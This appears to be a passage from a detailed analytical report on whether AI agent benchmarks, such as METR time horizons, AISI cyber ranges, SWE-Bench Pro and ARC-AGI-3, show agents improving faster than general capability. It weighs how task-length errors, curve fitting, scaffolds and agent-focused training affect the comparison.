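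A shared artefact would cancel out of the comparison between agents and general capability only if it inflated both series equally. In the extreme case where the steeper slopes exaggerated the index's recent growth by the full factor of 1.5 and METR's series was not inflated at all, the index would have sped up by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.9. That is less than the horizon's 1.4, so agents would have gained on general capability instead of lagging. Nobody has measured either distortion well enough to rule this out.

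### The top of METR's suite

METR has too few tasks near the top of the range. Its *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five of them, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Estimates of task length can be badly wrong. METR found that a fifth of its estimates were off by more than a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

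Errors in estimated task length don't cancel out at the top of the scale, because the longest estimates are disproportionately overestimates. The horizons of the strongest models therefore tend to come out too high. METR acknowledges in a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

The shape of the curve also matters more for strong models. Almost all the tasks are shorter than such a model's horizon, so the data constrain the curve on only one side of the point where it crosses 50%. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 inflated recent horizons in this way.

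A milder form of the problem remains because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures make METR's curve shallower. When METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

METR tried several other ways of estimating the horizon, and the table shows how two of them change the apparent surge from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, with GPT-5's horizon held at 3.6 hours. To adjust for errors in task length, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to lengths without noise.

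| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Index points per doubling since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 h | 2.8 |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 h | 4.0 |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7.6 h | 4.5 |
| Shared slope, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7.9 h | 4.4 |

The rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 4.0, so the surge disappears with any of the three alternatives. The shared slope deserves particular weight because it predicted held-out tasks best of all the curves METR tried. Holding GPT-5 fixed is a simplification, but METR found that the choice of curve generally affects other models less. It also found that noise in task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The noise adjustment is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

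METR did not warn about measurements above 16 hours until May 2026, but the table suggests that the problem had already begun with Opus 4.6. In its reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR concedes that this model's real horizon is too long for it to measure accurately. Longer tasks would help, but they would not automatically extend the scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might flatten again, or steepen, beyond the suite's present limit of 30 hours, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect the change.

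### The 80% horizon

METR calculates its 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent check on whether agents have outpaced the index. If the log-odds of success fall by β with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is ln(4)/β doublings below the 50% horizon, because an 80% chance has log-odds of ln(4). The two can therefore grow at different rates only if β changes. Better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes make the curve shallower.

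The choice of success threshold can still reverse a conclusion about a single step between models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 the index rose five points, which predicts 1.25 doublings at 4.0 points per doubling. The 50% horizon doubled 1.3 times, but the 80% horizon, by Lewis's figures, grew by only about 40%, or half a doubling, on the same attempts at the same tasks. Part of that gap probably comes from the curve fitted to the results, since METR finds that reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

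The 80% horizon also depends on the definition of 80% success. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average chance over all tasks of that length. The second is lower because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, while METR's estimate is 15 minutes.

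METR's statisticians replied that their method is closer in spirit to the second definition, and that a model one of them had built gave 80% horizons about twice METR's, rather than far below them. One likely reason for the difference is that Moss treated estimated task lengths like timed ones, so errors in the estimates looked like real variation in difficulty. The two definitions mostly differ in the level of the horizons they give, not in growth rate, so either could support a comparison with the index if every model's horizon used the same one.

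## What do other agent benchmarks show about growth since 2024?

Outside METR's suite, cybersecurity is the clearest case of agents improving faster than general capability, and most of the evidence for it dates from April 2026 onwards. Coding scores have also risen very quickly, though perhaps no faster than the general index implies. In other kinds of agent work, the few measurements over time do not show agents improving faster than general capability.

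### The agent axis

The lab that built the four-axis model also tracked the best models on each axis over time. It drew many plausible sets of abilities, took the highest value reached by each date in each set, and calculated how fast that value rose over the latest 18 months. It found no slowdown on any axis it tracked, and thought that agent ability might be speeding up with the newest releases.

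The slopes of the agent and fluid intelligence axes can't be compared directly because the axes have no common unit. They can be compared only through the human test-takers, whom the lab placed on every axis. In late August 2026, the best models were about level with a skilled generalist on the agent axis, and the lab projected that they would surpass a committee of domain experts by mid-2027. They were also near the skilled generalist on fluid intelligence, but the lab did not expect them to reach a single domain expert until spring 2027, or a top performer until mid-2028. Measured against people, agent ability seems to be growing faster than fluid intelligence.

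However, the human positions on the agent axis rest on very little data. Only one human score in the model comes from an agent benchmark, the 72% scored on OSWorld by people unfamiliar with the software. The other positions depend heavily on the rule that experts must be at least as good as generalists, which sets their order but not the distance between them. In the model's minority solution, the human groups sit so much lower that AI models would soon have passed them all. The 95% intervals for the crossing dates span years on every axis and are widest on the agent axis.

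The apparent acceleration is also weak evidence. The lab excluded models whose ability it could not estimate well, but made exceptions for important frontier releases. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high because it is often the one with the largest upward error. A few new models with few scores could therefore make the trend in record estimates look steeper. However, the statistical model assumes steady improvement within each model family, which should smooth out a real acceleration.

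### Cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a cybersecurity index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The index can be used to detect a sudden jump, but not to compare long-run growth rates. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

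At the general index's pace of 14 points a year, those leads equal about 8 points and 3.5 points. The general index had no matching jump, because its record has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. But Mythos Preview has no general index value, so some of its cybersecurity lead may reflect a lead in general capability. A general jump is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's smaller lead, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released before and after it, were both slightly below the general trend line.

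The jump was also narrower than a general gain in cyber skill. Epoch AI found it less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at discovering unknown weaknesses. It also reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with similar funding.

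The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures cyber skill by how long tasks take humans, as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The table converts these figures to index points per doubling, alongside AISI's calculation from METR's data. A lower number means faster growth relative to the index.

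| 80% horizon | Doubling time | Index points per doubling, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 9.3 |
| Cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.5 |
| METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 4.9 |
| METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months | 4.7 |

Up to February 2026, cyber horizons grew no faster relative to the index than software horizons did. Leaving out any single model changes AISI's 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the comparison does not depend on one release. The fall from 9.3 to 5.5 is harder to interpret because AISI gives a starting date only for the later estimate. If the earlier estimate included models from before September 2024, when the general index was rising more slowly, 9.3 is too high.

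Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both cyber trends. AISI can't tell how far above, because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five. AISI also stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (units of text that a model processes) to keep old and new models comparable. Recent models gain the most from larger token budgets, so this limit probably hides some of the growth. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

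When AISI published these results, it did not know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, but its later tests favour a faster trend. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, called The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

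AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The failed prediction is useful evidence because AISI made it before seeing the scores. But the range was easier than planned. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

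AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI was comparing cyber skill with earlier cyber skill, not with general capability.

### Why a percentage gain needs a slope

Successes went from none to all, although GPT-6 Astra's general index is only about five points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Whether that gain is larger than the index predicts depends on how steeply the benchmark's success rate rises with the index.

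*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is a useful test case because it compares two models from the same developer. Irregular ran both on its own cyber benchmarks. In the table, the gain in logits is the change in the log-odds of success. The last column divides that gain by the models' 4.9-point difference on the general index, which gives the slope a benchmark would need for the index to explain the whole gain.

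| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.35 | 0.48 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.14 | 0.23 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.36 | 0.28 |

For comparison, WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is a fairly steep 0.21. Three of the four gains require a slope steeper than ARC-AGI's, which suggests that Astra improved more at these tasks than its general index predicts. This excess is far from certain, because at the bottom of the 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's index, the gap between the models would be 7.3 points and CyScenarioBench would require a slope of only 0.19.

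GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so either the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard tasks are for AI models or the samples are small. Neither model solved any task at the top level, which Irregular calls Elite.

The same calculation applies to coding. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 logits. At 14 points a year, the general index rises 9.3 points in that time, so a slope of 0.28 logits per index point would explain the whole gain. With WeirdML's slope, the score would have reached only 39%, and with ARC-AGI's, 68%. Agents seem to have improved more than the index predicts, unless SWE-Bench Pro has an unusually steep slope, which is possible if its tasks are all about equally hard.

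The top of that range is also suspect. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken. If the broken tasks rejected every correct solution, no model could legitimately score above about 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore means that models can pass many of the broken tasks, perhaps because some tests are too lenient or because the models have seen the original fixes. Such gains would look like agent progress in the score, whatever their cause.

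Different benchmarks may count success differently. Epoch's cyber data include some benchmarks on which a model gets one attempt per task, and others on which OpenAI gives it 16 attempts and counts the task as solved if any succeeds. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt scores 10% under the first rule and 81% under the second. The index can adjust for this difference by giving each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, but a comparison of raw percentages does not adjust for it.

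Results also depend on how much a model can spend. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, but MirrorCode, in which models rebuild whole programs, allows far more. One run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. Epoch estimates that the hardest of MirrorCode's 25 programs would take an engineer without AI weeks to months, much longer than METR's longest task.

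Claude Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode with 56% in June 2026, and the best score was the same in early July. MirrorCode could eventually show whether horizons continue to keep up with the index after METR's suite runs out of hard enough tasks, but results from one summer are too few to estimate a growth rate. Percentage gains on the Remote Labor Index, one of the three benchmarks that define the agent axis, also need careful interpretation because models complete few of its tasks. A rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 logits, about nine times as much as a rise from 50% to 52%.

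### Is the lead confined to coding and cybersecurity?

The best comparison across fields is still METR's mid-2025 study, which expressed existing benchmarks in human working time and found that horizons doubled every two to six months. The horizon on Mock AIME, a school mathematics contest in which the model only answers questions, doubled about every three months, while the horizon on METR's own agent tasks doubled about every four. Over the period of that study, a non-agent skill grew at least as fast as the best-known agent one, which complicates the claim that agents in general have pulled ahead.

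Horizons for computer use were much shorter than the others but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Bad mouse clicks may explain the short horizons on OSWorld, but they are a less convincing explanation for WebArena, where horizons were similarly short even though the model is given the underlying structure of each web page.

METR had to estimate some of these horizons from a single overall score per model, which can distort growth rates. Without results for individual tasks, METR could not tell how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so it assumed the average from its own suite, a fall of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length. Under that assumption, a gain of one logit lengthens the horizon by 1.7 doublings. If the true fall is 1.2 logits, the same gain adds only 0.8 doublings, and the horizon has grown half as fast as estimated. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming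 contest problems, METR found that this method gave faster growth than the full data did. OSWorld's growth rate depends on the same method.

Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty in some fields. On several video benchmarks, models do almost as well on long videos as on short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. A horizon in hours or dollars would mean little on these tests, so the method can't extend the comparison to every kind of agent work.

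Since then, AISI's cyber series has added much more careful measurements in another field, and its growth before April 2026 fell within METR's range. No human-time series for office work or computer use has yet shown a jump like the later one in cybersecurity.

Some agent skills seem to have hardly improved. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. In July 2026, Epoch reported little evidence that they do. This result covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show a trend. But long projects often require learning from earlier attempts, and strong coding agents apparently had little of this skill.

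The most direct counter-evidence comes from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post, the technology writer Ramez Naam read the 80% horizon on these tasks as flat from January to July 2026. The general index rises about seven points in six months. At 4.0 points per doubling, the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon should have more than tripled. If Naam's reading is right, the horizon on these tasks fell by almost two doublings relative to the general index, while cyber scores were jumping ahead of it.

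Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison for June to October. OpenAI's internal horizon grew in those months, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam argues that predictions of METR's horizon from the general index greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He argues this happens because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones people meet at work. That would also explain why the strongest gains are in coding and cybersecurity, where a program can check whether the tests pass or the attack succeeds.

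One weakness of OpenAI's data is that the tasks aren't fixed, as they are in benchmarks. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder problems that take people the same number of hours. Success rates at each length would then stay level even if the agents had improved a great deal. The flat horizon is therefore stronger evidence against a large, general agent lead than against a smaller or narrower one.

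It is also uncertain which index best measures general capability. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a METR report on Anthropic that uses the company's internal index instead of Epoch's public one. METR found that AI progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Epoch's public index shows no such acceleration. If the internal index is the better measure, Claude's general ability was rising faster then than Epoch's figures suggest, and part of the apparent lead of Claude agents in early 2026 was general progress. Outsiders can't check this because the data behind the report are private.

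## How much of an agent score comes from the scaffold?

Better scaffolds would explain a positive residual trend only if they helped agent tasks more than other tasks and if that help grew over time. Scaffolds probably help agent tasks most, because a model hardly needs one to answer an exam question in a single response. The evidence that this help has grown is much weaker, and there is almost none for METR's task horizons.

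### Why the help has to grow

Suppose the index of the best models rises 15 points a year and an agent benchmark has a known slope of 0.1 logits per index point. The index then predicts a gain of 1.5 logits a year on that benchmark. The table compares this prediction with two kinds of scaffold bonus.

| Year | Predicted from the index | With a fixed bonus of 0.5 logits | With a bonus that grows by 0.3 logits a year |
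|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 27% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 57% |
| 2 | 82% | 88% | 89% |

The fixed bonus leaves the residual trend at zero, while the growing bonus gives a trend of +0.3 logits a year. The scores in year 2 are almost the same in both cases, so a test of scaffolds at a single date can't show whether the bonus is fixed or growing.

The fixed bonus adds 9 percentage points in year 0, 12 in year 1 and 6 in year 2, although the scaffold does not change. So a percentage-point gap that narrows as scores approach 100% is poor evidence that scaffolds matter less than they used to.

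### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

If commercial scaffolds had been adding more and more to agent performance, they should by now beat a simple loop by a wide margin. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether they do on the 228-task suite. It used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare Anthropic's Claude Code with METR's ReAct scaffold, which lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. It used GPT-5 to compare OpenAI's Codex with METR's more complicated Triframe scaffold, in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

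Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens and raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. Earlier, rougher tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major gains.

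The tests may understate what the products can do. Both products are designed for users who check in on the work, but the tests had no user, and GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more. METR's adaptations of the two products were also still rough.

Liu and Han (2026) found much the same on coding tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, then reran the same combinations unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. Where the data were good enough to bound the difference between two scaffolds, it was at most 2 to 5 percentage points. In the exceptions, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

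*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The outcomes still differed between the scaffolds on 12 of the 39 tasks. The paper treats this as evidence that scaffolds affect how agents solve problems, but without a rerun we can't tell how many of the 12 differences are due to chance.

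Longer work doesn't seem to favour elaborate scaffolds either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests, each building on the code from the previous one. It tested four recent models, each with mini-SWE-agent and three richer scaffolds. None of the twelve combinations of a model and a richer scaffold completed more chains than the same model did with mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent's lead ranged from zero to 29 points and was statistically significant in five of the twelve comparisons.

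Scaffolds made a larger difference to older models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose one, using models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Not all such gains are legitimate, and Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one scaffold for τ-Bench because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

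The largest differences between scaffolds come from public SWE-bench results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, identified the model and scaffold behind each submission where the records allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst scaffolds for the same model were typically 15.6 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, solved from 168 to 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 1.2 logits.

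One scaffold, epam-ai-run, appeared three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Some of that spread may come from better scaffold design, but some may come from the model, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the leaderboard's labels are inconsistent. Teams also put very different amounts of effort into their submissions, so these ranges are a generous estimate of what scaffolds alone can do.

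### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of a scaffold greatly changing a score. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs relative to a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

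| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores usually quoted, 62.7% for the Standard scaffold and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter, are the best for each and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the score rises from 62.7% with Standard to 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter score is 34 points above the best Standard score. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

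OpenAI had already tried the same two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its ranking, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support this finding.

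Mixing the two scaffolds can create a trend out of almost nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people repeated a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard scaffold. In log-odds, that comparison shows a gain of 9.4 logits. With the Standard scaffold for both models, the gain is 3.0. (Log-odds are only a rough unit here, because the score measures efficiency and not the share of games solved.)

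A gain of 3.0 logits is still very large. Astra's general index is 4.9 points higher, so the index would explain the whole gain only if the benchmark had a slope of 0.61 logits per point, about three times the slope of the original ARC-AGI. Astra therefore probably beat its predicted score on this benchmark even without a change of scaffold.

ARC-AGI-3 also provides the best evidence that scaffold gains can grow. Changing the scaffold added 1.4 logits to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 3.7 to Astra's at maximum effort. However, the two results come from different sets of games, and near 100% a small change in score produces a large change in log-odds. If Astra had scored 95% with the Provider Adapter, its gain would have been 2.4 logits.

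Memory matters a lot in these games, so the result may not carry over to software work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a small change to an agent's prompt on three benchmarks. The change raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 configurations and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark, but had small, mixed effects on Terminal-Bench.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

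If stronger models gained less from scaffolds, the bonus would shrink as models improved, and scaffolds would push the residual trend down instead of up. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model, gained much more. A scaffold sometimes hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash because the extra rules disrupted answers it already got right.

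The SWE-bench records show a similar decline. The epam-ai-run scaffold solved 95 more tasks than the SWE-agent scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap may have narrowed partly because scores were higher, which left fewer unsolved tasks.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the idea more directly and registered the prediction in advance. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models three times on each question with ReAct, with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and with one that writes a plan before carrying it out. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap between its scores with the best and worst scaffolds, at 28 percentage points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

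A software fault crashed many of the Claude runs, and if those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus 4.7 is 14 points rather than 28. In Starace's experiment, ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of web search, so the gap reflects both the tools and how the scaffold organises the work. The experiment compares five models of differing strength from roughly the same recent period, so it can't show how scaffold gains changed after 2024.

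### The model's share and the scaffold's share

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tried to divide agent performance into parts. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on scientific work in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown compounds. They also estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain by applying item response theory (IRT) to its answers on separate question sets. They then used a statistical model to predict success at the agent tasks from these abilities and the details of the set-up.

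Of the variation in results that the statistical model could explain, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The 1.5% is small partly because the two scaffolds were so alike. One was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and actions as one stream of text. The other used structured tool calls, in which the model names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. The tools and the rest of the set-up were identical. The models' release dates ranged from 2024 to late 2025, which made the model's share larger.

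Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, got a very different result with more varied scaffolds. They analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 model configurations and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. After pooling the benchmarks, they could not tell whether differences between models or between scaffolds were larger, as the probability was about 50% either way.

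They also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks agents, on a scale where 1 means the ranking would be the same under new conditions. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For models alone, it ranged from 0.148 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.841. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise reliability for models by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having tried so few scaffolds, only two on most of the nine benchmarks.

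The scaffold's share therefore depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to compare. Neither study measures growth. If the quality of the available scaffolds had stayed the same since 2024, scaffolds could account for half the differences between agents in any one month but none of the improvement since then.

### METR's change of infrastructure

In January 2026 METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It enlarged its task suite at the same time, so the changes in its published horizons, some of more than half, had several causes.

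To separate the causes, METR ran five models in both systems on the old tasks.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −0.1 |

The changes go in both directions, and METR attributes most of the shift in its published figures to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. But GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on tasks in Vivaria, which METR takes as a sign that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two.

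The apparent growth rate also depended somewhat on the software used to run the same tasks and models. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect, a difference of about a tenth, though much of that difference comes from GPT-4o and may be noise.

This comparison shows how much horizons depend on software details, but it provides little evidence about progress in scaffold design because METR used simple scaffolds in both systems. Testing the scaffold explanation would require comparing a typical scaffold from 2024 with a typical one from 2026, which METR did not do.

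### When developers train a model for its scaffold

Models and scaffolds are increasingly developed to work together, so it is becoming less accurate to treat a scaffold as something added to a finished model, as all these comparisons do. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to summarise long conversations, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold without those features removes something the model learned to rely on. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models.

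The effects of model and scaffold are then no longer additive. In an invented example, an old model scores 0 logits with an old scaffold and 0.2 with a new one. A new model, which its developer trained with the new scaffold, scores 1.0 with the old scaffold and 2.0 with the new one. The total gain is 2.0 logits. If we upgrade the scaffold first, the scaffold gets credit for 0.2 and the model for 1.8. If we upgrade the model first, each gets credit for 1.0. Both calculations are correct, and there is no neutral way to choose between them.

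How much a scaffold helps depends on the model. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, the difference between two scaffolds depended significantly on the model in six of nine tests, and in two cases the scaffold that was better with one model was worse with another. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better at web tasks with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

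METR picks a scaffold for each model, which makes the comparison fairer, but each horizon then depends on the best pairing of model and scaffold METR found. METR's researcher also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might do much better in the Codex scaffold than GPT-5 did, though probably not enough to double the horizon.

Models can also take over work that scaffolds used to do. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes in the Standard scaffold were unusually precise and dense, with a shorthand it invented for each game. The model itself supplied some of the memory that a better scaffold would provide. In a fixed-scaffold test, this counts as progress in the model.

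### How much could scaffolds explain?

Scaffolds probably explain very little of METR's horizons. The residual trend up to late 2025 was close to zero, and METR kept using simple scaffolds that did about as well as the commercial ones. At four index points per doubling, the extra half doubling between Vivaria and Inspect equals two index points over 18 months in which the index rose by more than 20. An error of that size could create or hide a small residual trend, but not a large one.

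Scaffolds could matter more for published benchmark scores, because developers often choose their own scaffold and change it between releases. If SWE-Bench Pro's slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, the index would leave about 0.65 logits of the benchmark's 2.6-logit gain unexplained. The typical gap between the best and worst scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, 15.6 points, equals 0.63 logits near a score of 50%, so switching from a poor scaffold to a good one would be enough to explain the rest of the gain. If the slope were as shallow as WeirdML's, the unexplained part would be about 1.9 logits, more than the whole range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

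Developers can make that kind of switch only once. After that, the residual can keep growing only if scaffolds keep improving, and the recent coding experiments found that scaffolds had little advantage over a minimal loop. Scaffolds might have helped raise coding scores in 2024 and 2025, while teams were still learning to build them, but they are unlikely to explain continued growth in 2026. They could still account for a large part of the gain in long interactive tasks like ARC-AGI-3, where the scaffold determines what the model remembers.

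## How much comes from training aimed at agent tasks?

Training aimed at agent tasks clearly raises agent scores, and it is probably the main reason models of similar general ability differ so much as agents. It could explain continued growth in 2026 better than scaffolds can, because developers can keep adding training tasks. But there is little evidence that it has already made agent scores grow faster than general capability, since most experiments measure agent scores but not general ability.

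### How developers train agents

In reinforcement learning, the developer puts a model in a simulated environment, such as a copy of a software project with a request for a change, and lets it work until it stops. A program grades the result. The training algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

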